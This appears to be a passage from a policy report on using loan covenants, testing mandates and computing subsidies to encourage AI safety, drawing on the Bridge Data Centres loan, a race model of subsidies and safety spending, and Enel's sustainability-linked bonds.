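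For the most capable models, Warner proposes mandatory testing before release, led by the National Security Agency. Several other senators have also preferred mandates. Josh Hawley's bill of September 2025 would have the Energy Department test advanced systems and would fine companies that did not comply at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). A draft from Marsha Blackburn, described by MeriTalk, would also require certain developers to submit advanced systems to that department. A draft bill described in Axios' *AI+ Government* would require large developers to write risk plans and report critical incidents. Bernie Sanders's bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (Sanders, 2026) goes furthest and would halt construction until Congress passes legislation.

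A mandate has an advantage over a funding condition because it also applies to developers that want nothing from the government. A funding condition is quicker to introduce, since a president can add one to federal leases without a vote in Congress. But the next president can remove it as easily, and in this case did so after six months.

### The Bridge loan

Private lenders began attaching their own conditions in late 2026, covering where AI chips end up rather than how models behave. Citing Bloomberg, Dina (2026) reports in *Citi and JPMorgan reportedly add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* that Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase added terms on US chip exports to a proposed loan for Bridge Data Centres, a Singapore company owned by the investment firm Bain Capital. The terms make Bridge responsible for following US export controls and the Entity List, a government list of organisations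 to which exports need a licence. A breach could let the banks call a default. Bloomberg's sources said the wording was more specific than the usual sanctions clauses and could still change.

The two banks had reason to be careful. In 2025 they each committed $120.28 million to a $2.8 billion loan for Bridge's data centre in Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *Asia bankers fear US scrutiny of loans involving chips, China*. Bridge's customers included Megaspeed, which US investigators later suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips into China. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing. The Information's *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks* says the banks overlooked the danger from their borrower's customer.

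Bridge told its lenders in February 2026 that it had replaced Megaspeed with another cloud company. By October it wanted to enlarge the loan to about $6.6 billion, according to The Business Times' *Bain’s Bridge Data Centres seeks to upsize loan to US$6.6 billion*. The banks could then ask for new terms. AI companies often return to lenders, so a lender that wanted a safety clause would probably not have to wait for a ten-year loan to end.

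On 16 November the US government announced that companies in several countries, including Malaysia, would need licences to buy advanced American chips. NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs* reports that data centres anywhere that already lease a lot of computing power to Chinese firms got 90 days to obtain a separate licence. Bridge's clients include ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. By 26 November some lenders had postponed a decision on the enlarged loan while they looked into it further.

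### How a covenant works, from promise to repayment

Loan agreements enforce a condition like this in a series of steps. The examples here are illustrations, not the terms of the Bridge loan.

| Step | What happens | Chip exports | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | The borrower states a fact, often again each time it draws money | All chips at the site arrived legally | The borrower knows of no serious misuse of its models |
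| Reporting duty | The borrower must tell lenders about certain changes | A new customer starts using the chips | An evaluator finds a serious fault |
| Breach | A statement proves false or the borrower breaks a promise | A listed company gets access | A safeguard score falls below the agreed floor |
| Cure period | The borrower has a fixed time to put things right | It ends the customer's access | It repairs the safeguard and retests |
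| Waiver | Lenders agree to overlook the breach, often for a fee or new terms | They allow time for a licence | They allow time for a second test |
| Acceleration | Lenders demand all their money back at once | The loan falls due | The loan falls due |

The lawyers' advice of March 2026 in National Law Review would fill in parts of the last column. Besides the governance covenants, which the lawyers see partly as an early warning of trouble, it suggests that borrowers make representations about their right to train on customer data, the legality of their data sources and the absence of known misuse of their models. But a developer that never looks for misuse can truthfully say that it knows of none, so the misuse representation needs a duty to test alongside it.

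Waivers are a normal part of lending. In 2024 the owners of AirTrunk, an Australian data-centre company, planned to ask lenders to waive a clause requiring the company to refinance when it changed hands. Bloomberg News' *AirTrunk’s Owners Said to Seek A Waiver From Current Lenders* reports that four banks arranged A$7 billion, enough to replace all of AirTrunk's debt, in case some lenders refused. A borrower with good alternatives can therefore negotiate over a covenant.

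Acceleration usually requires a vote by lenders holding more than half, or two-thirds, of the debt. Citigroup and JPMorgan together provided only 8.6% of the 2025 Bridge loan. If the two banks, which wanted the clause, held similar shares of the new loan, they could not enforce it without other lenders. About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders told Bloomberg that their firms had not changed their terms, because US banks had more to lose if something went wrong. One or two safety-minded banks in a large syndicate would also need other lenders' votes to enforce such a clause.

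Even united lenders would seldom gain from acceleration. Let *r* be the share of their money that they would recover by demanding it now, *s* the share they would recover if they waited and the borrower then defaulted, and *p* the chance of that default. Ignoring interest, waiting is worth 1 − *p*(1 − *s*), so acceleration pays only if

*p* > (1 − *r*) / (1 − *s*)

If *r* is 70% and *s* is 40%, the chance of default must exceed 50%. A failed safety test would rarely raise it that far. The borrower can make the same calculation, so the threat of acceleration will do little to change its behaviour.

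Lenders have more power before they pay out the money. According to The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*, the Indonesian cloud company Zankore signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September 2026. The company had drawn none of it by December, when its lenders were asking whether the chips could legally go to Indonesia. A lawyer quoted in the article said that lenders may refuse to release money for chips until the borrower shows a US licence. A safety clause could likewise let lenders withhold money until the borrower meets its terms.

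### When the borrower does not train the model

A safety clause in the Bridge loan would have bound the company that runs the data centres rather than the one that trains the models. Bridge has sold computing power to cloud companies, which supply it to others, so the company that trains a model may be two or three contracts away from the bank. Biden's order had a similar weakness. The data centre's owner or operator would have signed the evaluation agreement, which covered every model at the site, but the order expressly allowed different companies to own the facilities and to work in them. An owner cannot hand over a tenant's model for testing unless the lease allows it.

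Lenders have already asked data-centre clients for details of who uses their chips, NDTV Profit's *Banks Put Data Center Clients Under The Microscope On AI Chips* reports, and operators may in turn ask customers to identify users and report changes of use. Adding a safety clause to the lease would make a site appeal to fewer tenants. A lawyer quoted by NDTV Profit warned that limits on the final use of computing power could make some projects less valuable and less resilient. A large AI developer with a choice of data centres could refuse the clause.

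Another solution is to tie the loan to a public fact about the tenant, so that the tenant doesn't have to cooperate. GMI Cloud has been seeking $300 million to buy chips for use by the Chinese company Tencent. One proposed covenant would require GMI to repay the whole loan early if the US put Tencent on a list of restricted parties, according to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*. A safety equivalent would need an official body to publish which developers or models had failed safety evaluations. NIST's list of verified models under the SAFE AI Act would be a start, though only for abusive images.

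That covenant is easy to check because the Entity List is public, so anyone can see whether a company is on it and when it was added. A safety result is harder to check because it depends on the choice of test, the testers' effort and the version of the model, and two competent evaluators may disagree. Even with this clear rule, banks that had lent against data centres for years still had to launch large reviews to find out who was using the chips. With AI safety, the parties would have to agree on the standard as well as find the facts.

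Lenders would also have a weaker motive to enforce safety conditions than export-control conditions. If a tenant loses its right to use American chips, a site that depends on that tenant can lose its rent, and the lender's collateral is at risk. After a safety failure, the operator could usually rent the same chips to someone else. A US bank may also fear penalties or political trouble for helping to break export controls, but it faces no such threat for financing a model with poor safeguards.

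Legislation could change that without any new loan clause. DBS, Singapore's largest bank, told reporters that its standard terms already include warranties that the borrower complies with applicable laws. If Congress made safety testing compulsory, a developer that skipped the tests could breach its loan terms as well as the law. A data-centre company whose tenant skipped the tests would be in breach only if its own contract covered the tenant's conduct.

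## A race model of computing subsidies and safety spending

South Korea's contest and the tax credits that OpenAI requested would both make computing power cheaper for AI developers. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modeled mathematically how cheaper computing affects safety when developers are racing each other. They found that it can help or harm, depending largely on the "safety tax", the performance a developer gives up to make its system safe. A developer may also lose customers, because delaying a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

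### Who plays and what they choose

In the model, developers compete to build a new and possibly dangerous technology. Each buys computing power at a price r per unit and splits it between performance and safety. They all choose once, at the same time. A government or cloud company outside the race wants a safe outcome and can change the price.

Two equations turn computing into results:

p = B × Xₚ^β

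s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

A developer uses Xₚ units of computing for performance and Xₛ for safety. Its performance is p, and s is the odds that it does not cause a disaster, so s = 19 means odds of 19 to 1, or a 95% chance of no disaster. B and A are its productivity at performance and safety, respectively. The exponents β and α set how quickly each result grows with computing. With an exponent of 0.5, four times the computing gives twice the result.

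The parameter θ is the safety tax. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer spends more on safety. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety. θ can also be negative, for instance in a market where only safe products perform well. The paper's example is driverless cars.

A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of the total performance of all the developers. The winner gets a prize worth 1 and the others get nothing. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer pays a cost d, whoever caused it. Harm to the public does not enter the developers' calculations. Each developer therefore maximises

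u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)

where σ is the probability that no disaster happens. In the main version any developer can cause one, so σ is the product of all the developers' individual chances of staying safe, s/(1 + s). In an alternative version only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

Jensen and colleagues looked for Nash equilibria, in which no developer can gain by changing only its own spending. The equations have no simple general solution, so they wrote a program that recalculates each developer's best response to the others until the choices stop changing. They checked each of their four claims at many combinations of values, and they call them robust observations rather than strict mathematical results.

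### What the model predicts

Suppose two developers are identical and the price of computing falls for both. A disaster becomes more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. In other words, cheaper computing increases the risk when performance grows faster than the developers' ability to make it safe. This result holds in both versions of the model.

A large enough subsidy to a single developer can bring the probability of a safe outcome as close to 100% as the funder likes, provided that the developers lose something in a disaster. Its rivals become practically unable to compete, so the favoured developer can use its subsidised computing for safety. A smaller subsidy may make a safe outcome less likely. The result also assumes that the prize is fixed. A developer that profits from better performance even without rivals would keep spending on performance.

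If one developer is more productive at performance than the other, the best recipient of a modest subsidy depends on the safety tax, θ. When any developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the less productive one is safer at low θ, and subsidising the more productive one is safer once θ is high enough. When only the winner can cause a disaster, the more productive developer is the safer recipient whenever θ is above −1. But in the paper's example, where one developer is twice as productive and the subsidy halves the recipient's price, giving no subsidy is safest when θ is high.

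The last result concerns developers that disagree about how hard safety is. If they disagree enough and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is safer to subsidise the developer that thinks safety is difficult. This does not hold if any developer can cause a disaster.

### Close races and cautious developers

A subsidy that closes the gap between two developers leads both to spend less on safety if safety measures greatly reduce performance, even though helping the one behind may seem fairer and safer. A close race gives both the strongest reason to spend on performance. When the two are level, a 1% improvement in performance adds 0.25 percentage points to a developer's chance of winning. When one has a 90% chance and the other 10%, the same improvement adds only 0.09 points for either of them.

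When the safety tax is low, the bigger danger is that a developer that has fallen behind will neglect safety to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people who were losing a simulated race chose unsafe development more often. A funder that backs the leader should therefore consider how the other developers will respond, especially if any of them could cause a disaster.

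Subsidising the more cautious developer can backfire for a similar reason. Its less cautious rival may respond by cutting safety spending, and the cautious developer may be unable to make up the difference. Jensen and colleagues also defined caution as expecting a disaster to be worse. Under many of the values they tested, subsidising the less cautious developer was then safer, because a lead reduced the pressure on it and its cautious rival did not cut safety spending as much in response. Every developer in the model wants to win, so a developer that cared only about safety would behave differently.

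### An illustration: halving the price of computing

The numbers in this example are a new calculation from the paper's equations, not results that Jensen and colleagues report. Take two identical developers in the version where either can cause a disaster, with α = β = 0.5 and d = 1. In equilibrium, each developer's spending satisfies

rXₛ = ασk and rXₚ = βσ(¼ − θk), where k = (½ + d)/(1 + s)

The ¼ comes from the incentive to compete when the race is level, and θk is the amount by which the safety tax weakens that incentive. Substituting both into the equation for s leaves the price only in the factor r^(θβ − α), so the effect of a price cut changes direction at θ = α/β, which is 1 here.

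The table compares a high safety tax with a low one. In both cases, A and B are set so that each developer starts with a 5% chance of causing a disaster. At full price, a unit of computing costs as much as the whole prize, so the quantities are small.

| Safety tax θ | Price r | Safety computing | Performance computing | Safety's share | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.034 | 0.045 | 43% | 9.8% |
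| 2 | 0.5 | 0.074 | 0.075 | 50% | 10.8% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.034 | 0.096 | 26% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.061 | 0.197 | 24% | 8.8% |

When the safety tax is high, cheaper computing leads the developers to more than double their safety computing and raise its share of the total. A disaster still becomes more likely, because they also buy 65% more computing for performance. When the safety tax is low, the share spent on safety falls, and the risk of disaster falls too. A funder that judged risk by the share of computing spent on safety would be misled in both cases.

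The developers don't necessarily benefit from the subsidy either. With the high safety tax, each developer's expected payoff falls from 0.275 to 0.264, because both race harder and neither gets ahead.

### If the subsidy depends on measured safety

None of the subsidies in the paper depends on how safe a developer is. Jensen and colleagues suggest that future work study contracts in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for a discount on computing. Extending the example with θ = 2 gives an idea of what such a contract might do, though this too is an inference from their model. The cost is what the funder pays for each developer, as a percentage of the prize.

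| Subsidy to both developers | Safety computing | Performance computing | Chance of disaster | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.034 | 0.045 | 9.8% | 0 |
| Half price on all computing | 0.074 | 0.075 | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| Half price on safety computing only | 0.061 | 0.053 | 8.7% | 3.0% |
| Half price on all computing for a developer with at most a 3% chance of causing a disaster | 0.095 | 0.045 | 5.9% | 7.0% |

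The conditional discount costs slightly less than the unconditional one and greatly reduces risk instead of increasing it. Both developers would accept it because each expects a payoff of 0.341 under the contract, compared with about 0.305 if it refuses and pays full price while its rival accepts.

The discount on safety computing alone is cheaper but works less well per developer. Because each developer is safer, it races a little harder and buys 18% more computing for performance. The 3% limit prevents this because any gain in performance makes the limit harder to meet, so almost all the extra computing goes to safety.

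All of this assumes the funder can measure a developer's chance of causing a disaster exactly. If developers could pass the test without becoming any safer, the contract would just halve the price of all their computing, and the risk would rise to 10.8%. When the safety tax is high, a subsidy that depends on a worthless test is therefore worse than no subsidy. A flawed test could also draw effort away from the kinds of safety it doesn't measure.

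### Rewarding more than a pass

Both developers in the example stop at exactly 3%, since the funder gives them nothing more for doing better. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in a model where a regulator bans any AI system that scores below a threshold. With the threshold alone, developers spend just enough to pass. The regulator then adds a contest. It pairs the passing systems at random and gives a premium, such as a tax credit, to the developer of the safer one in each pair.

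Developers now spend more than the threshold requires, and the extra amount rises with the value they place on the premium. For example, if those values were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, a developer that valued the premium at 0.4 would spend an extra 0.16. In simulations, the contest increased compliance by 20% and participation by 15%.

Bornstein and colleagues assume that the regulator's score is accurate and that developers can always buy more safety. Their model also has no race for performance, so it cannot show whether developers would spend a premium on faster development.

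### Where later models disagree

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* is more optimistic about subsidies than Jensen and colleagues are, but it studies subsidies for safety work rather than for computing in general. It also assumes that additional safety work never makes a model less useful, which removes most of the safety tax, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. In its analysis, the subsidy should go to the companies that adapt an AI model for their customers if they already invest in safety, and otherwise to the AI model's provider.

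The size of the safety tax is disputed. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. If that is right, cheap computing is less dangerous than the high-tax example suggests. Jensen and colleagues themselves cite evidence that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly as they grow. But making a model polite and harmless in conversation may reduce its performance much less than preventing a disaster would.

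*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that more resources per company always bring artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of companies is above or below a critical level. With few competitors, additional resources may improve safety (UChicago Harris, 2026). This supports limiting the number of developers before subsidising them. It also offers a safety argument for South Korea's decision to concentrate its computing on fewer companies.

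The models also differ on whether restraint by one developer spreads. According to UChicago Harris, if a company convincingly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), rivals' response depends on the size of the prize for leading the market compared with what each company would keep without it. If the prize is relatively small, rivals speed up. A funder that subsidised one company in return for a slower pace could not assume that the others would slow down.

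Gan's results also suggest that a condition on safety effort reduces risk less than one might hope. In a scenario with three racing companies and a 75% chance of catastrophe, Gan required each company to raise the share of its computing spent on safety from 5% to 25%. The risk fell only to 53.6%, partly because the companies raised the share spent on making models more capable from 50% to 75%, the most that the requirement allowed. Adding a common rule on speed to the same safety requirement reduced the risk to 4.1%. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates of the actual danger. Gan concludes that the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 would not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

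Rules that apply to only some developers may reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose model and another that adapts it. In this setup, a minimum safety standard can backfire unless it covers both companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds no such effect and attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs and competition.

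A funder could instead pay for safety research that every developer can use. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that face a risk of disaster whenever their technology gets ahead of a shared level of safety knowledge. The model has no subsidies, but faster growth in that knowledge makes it easier for the companies to hold back voluntarily. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities from each other, because each can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A funder could therefore help by requiring developers to disclose what their unreleased systems can do, even without a reliable safety score.

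## Sustainability-linked loans: interest rates tied to environmental targets

Companies already borrow on terms that resemble the conditional discount in the race example, with carbon emissions in place of disaster risk. In a sustainability-linked loan, the borrower may spend the money on anything, but the interest margin rises or falls with an indicator of its environmental or social record. The issuer of a green bond, by contrast, must spend the proceeds on environmental projects. The first sustainability-linked loans appeared in Europe in 2017, and the Italian power company Enel sold the first sustainability-linked bond in 2019. New sustainability-linked loans worldwide passed $715 billion in 2021, more than three times the 2020 total, according to Cuttino's *Private Debt for Public Good* in the Florida Law Review.

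### From indicator to interest rate

Trellis' *How ESG scores can affect the cost of credit* describes a two-year, $1.1 billion credit facility from the Japanese bank SMBC, which the American arm of the tyre maker Bridgestone disclosed in February 2021. The interest rate depends on the company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) risk scores from two outside firms, Sustainalytics and FTSE Russell. Bridgestone pays the lowest rate if it meets its targets on both scores, and a higher rate if its scores get worse. At the time, it was one level below Sustainalytics' best grade. If the discount were five basis points, a common figure in the US, Bridgestone would save $550,000 a year on a fully drawn facility.

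If a loan uses an outside score, the borrower and the bank don't have to design a measure. But the rating firm can change its method during the loan, and a single grade combines many things. Most borrowers instead choose a measure of their own operations. The clothing company Lululemon, for example, adds up the emissions from the goods and services it buys and from transporting them, then divides by its net revenue. Its loan sets a percentage cut from the 2018 figure for each year. Because the measure divides by revenue, a company that raises its prices will improve its result without cutting any emissions.

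Many contracts set two performance levels for each year. A borrower that reaches the higher level gets a discount on its interest margin, and one that falls short of the lower level pays a penalty. Between the two levels the margin stays the same, so a borrower that narrowly misses the higher one loses only the discount.

Once a year, the borrower sends a certificate with its results to the bank that administers the loan. Cuttino found that the certificate is due 90 to 240 days after the financial year ends. The new interest margin usually takes effect five business days after delivery and lasts until the next certificate is due. A result can therefore still determine the margin about 20 months after the end of the year it describes.

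The contract also has to deal with events, such as a merger, that move the indicator without any change in the borrower's conduct. For some of its debt, Enel promised to reach a certain share of renewable generating capacity. Enel's *Sustainability-Linked Financing Report* gives the company's 2022 share as 63.1%, excluding 531.1 megawatts of capacity from plants it had bought, as its contracts required. Counting those plants would have added only about 0.2 percentage points if all of them were renewable, but without such an exclusion a borrower could meet its target by buying renewable plants.

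A change in how an indicator is calculated can cause the same problem. Enel's main carbon indicator is the emissions of three greenhouse gases from fuel burned in its power stations, divided by the electricity and heat produced. According to its *Statement on KPI#1*, Enel converts methane and nitrous oxide into carbon dioxide equivalents with the latest values from the UN's climate panel. When the panel revises those values, the indicator changes slightly even if the power stations run as before. The contract can fix one edition of the values or adjust the target to match the new ones. Some American loans instead require the "sustainability agent", the bank that helps choose the targets, to negotiate new targets if the original measure is no longer available.

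### What 131 American contracts contain

Cuttino searched the US securities regulator's database for loan contracts that mentioned a sustainability agent or coordinator, then read and coded each one. The search produced 131 agreements that American companies had signed between June 2018 and December 2021. Of these, 78 contained working targets and were worth more than $145 billion. The other 53, worth more than $50 billion, only made it easier to add targets later.

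All but a few of the 78 working loans also adjust their price for the borrower's financial strength, usually its credit rating or level of debt. This allows a direct comparison of how much each kind of result matters to lenders.

| Term | Environmental or social result | Financial result |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the margin | 1 to 5 basis points each way | 60 to 100 basis points in total in nearly three-quarters of loans |
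| Loans that adjust the fee on undrawn money | 52% | 93% |
| Change in that fee | 0.5 to 1 basis point each way | At least 10 basis points in total in 87% of loans |
| A very poor result can cause a default | Never | Yes, through at least one financial covenant |

About 54% of the loans offer a discount of five basis points, and a quarter offer only one basis point. About two-thirds add an equal penalty if the borrower misses the target, while in most of the others the margin returns to its ordinary level. If a loan has several targets, the penalty applies only when the borrower misses all of them. At the computer maker HP, a change in credit rating can move the margin by 62.5 basis points, more than six times the maximum change from its target for executives' racial diversity.

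Monitoring of environmental and social results is also weaker than monitoring of financial results. An outside auditor has to certify them in 52% of the loans. About 20% use a score or building certificate from an outside firm, and the remaining quarter rely on the borrower's own calculations. In every loan, the banks disclaim any duty to check the results.

A borrower that sends no certificate pays the full penalty in 55% of the loans and returns to the ordinary margin in the other 45%. Only about a third of the loans have no penalty for missing a target, so roughly one in ten appears to penalize a reported miss but not a missing certificate. If an AI loan had those terms, a developer that expected a bad safety result would do better to skip the test. The contract should count a missing result as a failed one.

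Cuttino illustrates the sums involved with the airline JetBlue, which had a $550 million credit facility tied to an outside ESG score. If JetBlue borrowed all of it, the full discount of five basis points would save $275,000 a year. The difference between the full discount and the full penalty would be $550,000, about as much as JetBlue spent on advertising every four or five days. Companies usually leave most of such a facility undrawn, which would reduce the saving to $100,000 at most. By comparison, JetBlue spent $637 million on fifteen fuel-efficient aircraft in 2021.

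The study covers only contracts that public companies filed before the market had matured, and it did not measure whether borrowers went on to improve. Testing whether the loans caused any improvement would require comparing borrowers with similar companies on ordinary loans, because a company that already expects to improve has the most reason to sign. Many of the borrowers had good ESG records before they took out their loans.

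### Soft targets and late test dates

In March and April 2023, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked banks and other participants how the sustainability-linked loan market was working. Its *Review of the Sustainability-Linked Loans (SLL) Market* (2023) puts the typical step-up for financially strong borrowers at about 2.5 basis points, with a cap of around 5. Riskier borrowers faced 25 to 30 basis points. Step-ups had not grown since the market began, although interest rates had risen a lot.

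One firm told the FCA that of 250 loans completed in 2022, only 30% were fit for purpose and half had indicators that were not robust. This is one firm's opinion, but the FCA also found a reason targets might be weak. Banks count these loans towards their own sustainable finance goals, and some pay staff partly for reaching those goals. A banker paid this way gains from signing the loan whether or not its target is demanding. A bank that advertised its support for safe AI could face the same conflict of interest.

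Enel's early targets were not very demanding. It promised buyers of its 2019 bonds that renewables would make up 55% of its capacity by the end of 2021. The share was already 53.6% at the end of 2020 and reached 57.5% a year later. A 2020 bond required 60% by the end of 2022, and Enel reached 63.1%.

Even a demanding target has little effect if it is tested late in the life of the debt. The next table uses Enel's list of bonds to show how late its targets are tested. It spreads a penalty of 25 basis points over each bond's whole life, assuming that the higher rate begins with the first yearly interest period after the verified result is published. Enel missed the target on the first three bonds. The last two rows assume that it also misses those bonds' targets, with the same rate increase.

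| Bond | Life | Year tested | Time at the higher rate | Penalty averaged over the bond's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1.25 billion, due 2025 | 3.8 years | 2023 | 1 year | 6.5 basis points |
| €1 billion, due 2027 | 6 years | 2023 | 3 years | 12.5 basis points |
| $1 billion, due 2031 | 10 years | 2023 | 7 years | 17.5 basis points |
| €1 billion, due 2036 | 15 years | 2030 | 5 years | 8.3 basis points |
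| $1 billion, due 2052 | 30 years | 2040 | 11 years | 9.2 basis points |

A call option, which is the issuer's right to repay a bond early, can weaken the penalty further. An issuer that expects to miss its target could repay just before the higher rate starts and borrow again elsewhere. Whether this saves money depends on interest rates. The euro bonds on which Enel missed its target carried interest of 0.5% or less, while one it sold in February 2025 paid 3%. Replacing the old debt to avoid an extra 0.25% would have cost far more than the penalty. A developer that borrowed at a high rate could save money by repaying early if rates fell, so a lender might ask for a fee on any early repayment that follows a failed test.

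### Enel misses its 2023 target

In November 2020 Enel announced that by 2023 its power stations would emit no more than 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. They emitted 214 grams in 2020. From June 2021 the company sold ten bonds whose interest rates would rise by 25 basis points if it missed this target, and it tied several loans to it as well. One was a €120 million loan from the European Investment Bank, which is owned by the EU's member states (EIB, *BEI ed Enel stipulano un finanziamento sustainability-linked da 120 milioni di euro*, 2021).

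Emissions then rose to 225 grams in 2021 and 229 in 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine and gas ran short, Italy issued a decree requiring the national grid operator to get as much power as possible from coal until the end of September 2023. The operator classed Enel's coal plants as essential and required them to run at full capacity. In Spain, Enel's subsidiary had asked to close a large coal plant in June 2021, but the authorities kept it open until the end of 2023.

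By October 2023, the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, a think tank that studies bonds and climate, had predicted the missed target. It called success "highly unlikely" and estimated the extra interest at $27 million a year, according to Bloomberg's *Top Issuer in $250 Billion ESG Bond Market Risks Trigger Event*.

The final figure was 160 grams, 8% above the target. Enel (2024) disclosed this in its sustainability report that April, blamed the energy crisis and accepted the higher interest. The cost follows from the size of each debt:

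| Debt | Amount | Step-up | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five euro bonds | €5.75 billion | 25 basis points | €14.4 million |
| Five dollar bonds | $4.75 billion | 25 basis points | $11.9 million |
| Bank credit facility, if fully drawn | €13.5 billion | 5 basis points | €6.75 million |
| The same facility, if undrawn | €13.5 billion | Through the commitment fee | €2.4 million |

The bonds cost Enel about €25 million more a year. Over their remaining lives, the extra cost is roughly €83 million, according to Bloomberg's *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*. Adding up the interest periods left on each bond gives the same total. GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB* estimates up to €96 million. Bloomberg's *Enel Faces Higher Rate on €13.5 Billion Loan After Emission Miss* (2024) reports that the credit facility was the largest sustainability-linked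 loan in the world and the first known to have triggered a penalty. At the end of 2023, Enel was using just €41 million of its revolving credit lines.

The mechanism worked as written. Enel did not try to avoid paying, although it had a good excuse, since governments had ordered the coal plants to run. A year earlier, the Greek utility Public Power Corporation had missed a target on a €775 million bond for similar reasons. The bond's interest rate rose by 50 basis points, which cost the company about €4 million a year, according to S&P Global (2023).

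The contract did not address the fact that Enel could improve its indicator by selling power plants. Enel's emissions per kilowatt-hour fell by 30% in 2023, partly because it had sold its Russian business. GlobalCapital pointed out that the sale did not mean the Russian plants would close. A new owner can keep burning the same fuel, so Enel's figure improves without an equal fall in the world's emissions. An AI developer could similarly improve its safety evaluation results by moving a risky model to an affiliate that the loan did not cover.

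The penalty also went to people who had suffered no particular loss. After the announcement, the Enel bonds due to pay higher interest outperformed the company's other bonds by 0.59% on average, the pensions magazine IPE reports. Investors saw this as a useful hedge. Banks had been more nervous about the idea in 2020. GlobalCapital's *Toys or weapons?* reports that they feared the press would attack them for profiting from a borrower's environmental disaster. Lenders to an AI developer would have more reason to worry, because they would earn extra after a safety failure. The contract could avoid this by sending the extra interest to independent safety research.

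### Small penalties and public promises

The savings from avoiding these penalties are not generally expected to cover the cost of meeting the targets. Enel's penalty of €25 million a year was less than 0.2% of the €15.1 billion it counted as capital spending in 2022. Weeks before the result came out, *Takeaways Enel's sustainability-linked bonds performance targets* (Leung, 2024) called the possible cost insignificant to Enel's finances and concluded that the bonds gave too little incentive to cut emissions.

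Banks have a commercial reason to keep the rate adjustments small. Bloomberg explains that they often sell credit lines at thin margins to win more profitable business from the same customer. A steep penalty could drive that customer away.

Cuttino sees a deeper problem in who makes the loans. Of the agreements with working targets, 96% include a revolving credit line, which a bank usually keeps, and only 14% include a term loan, which banks often sell to investors. Seven agreements apply the targets to the credit line and expressly exclude the term loan. Investors who trade loans care a great deal about anything that affects the chance of default, so Cuttino infers that they do not think ESG results affect it enough to justify the discount. A lender hoping to sell an AI loan with a safety discount would have to persuade the same investors that the safety score helps predict repayment.

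Defenders put more weight on the link's effects inside the company. Bridgestone's treasurer told Trellis that the link's most important effect was "heightened visibility and accountability". A Citi executive said in the same article that the loans get treasury and sustainability staff working together. Alberto De Paoli, then Enel's finance chief, argued in 2021 that missing a target would make his company a less profitable and riskier investment, according to Trellis' *Will sustainability-linked loans drive a revolution in finance?*. On this view, even a small penalty can matter because it replaces a vague promise with a number that senior managers have to explain.

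The FCA's review offers some support for this, as it found that certain borrowers avoided these loans because they feared the scrutiny. But scrutiny depends on the results being published, and in the loans that Cuttino studied, a company could publicize the deal and then miss every target without the public being told. Enel's miss became news because bond investors needed to know about it. The visibility argument is therefore stronger for bonds than for private loans, and a loan to an AI developer would need a clause requiring the developer to publish the result.

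Sustainable Fitch, which rates green and sustainability-linked debt, welcomed Enel's miss as proof that the target had been ambitious, IPE reports. But Enel says it would have come in well below 148 grams without the energy crisis, so the miss may show bad luck more than ambition. An executive at the Danish pension fund PensionDanmark also welcomed the result, but warned that issuers might stop trying if their targets proved unrealistic.

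Enel's head of group finance, Alessandro Canta, also said that investors paid the company a premium on these bonds for taking the risk, and that without it Enel would have been offering the possible 25-basis-point penalty for nothing. GlobalCapital reported that most bankers doubted other issuers could get the same premium. If they are right, an ordinary borrower risks a penalty and gets little except publicity in return.

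Cuttino would keep the loans despite these faults, because lenders often see information the public does not, such as a borrower's supply-chain emissions or the make-up of its workforce. She proposes compulsory disclosure, certification for sustainability agents and government incentives for lenders, so that the parties bear more of the consequences when the borrower does badly. A public lender such as the European Investment Bank already has a reason to care about those consequences. In 2024 the bank agreed another loan with Enel's grid company, for €250 million, with both a step-up and a step-down. The terms depend on emissions of at most 125 grams by 2026 or 72 by 2030, and on how much Enel invests in activities that EU rules class as sustainable (EIB 2024).

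### The market in 2025 and 2026

Even before Enel missed its target, new sustainability-linked loans in Europe had fallen from €300 billion in 2021 to just over €200 billion in 2023, according to banking association figures cited by GlobalCapital. The main cause was fear of being accused of greenwashing, which means making false or exaggerated environmental claims. Existing loans still totaled about $1.6 trillion worldwide in April 2024, more than five times the total for sustainability-linked bonds.

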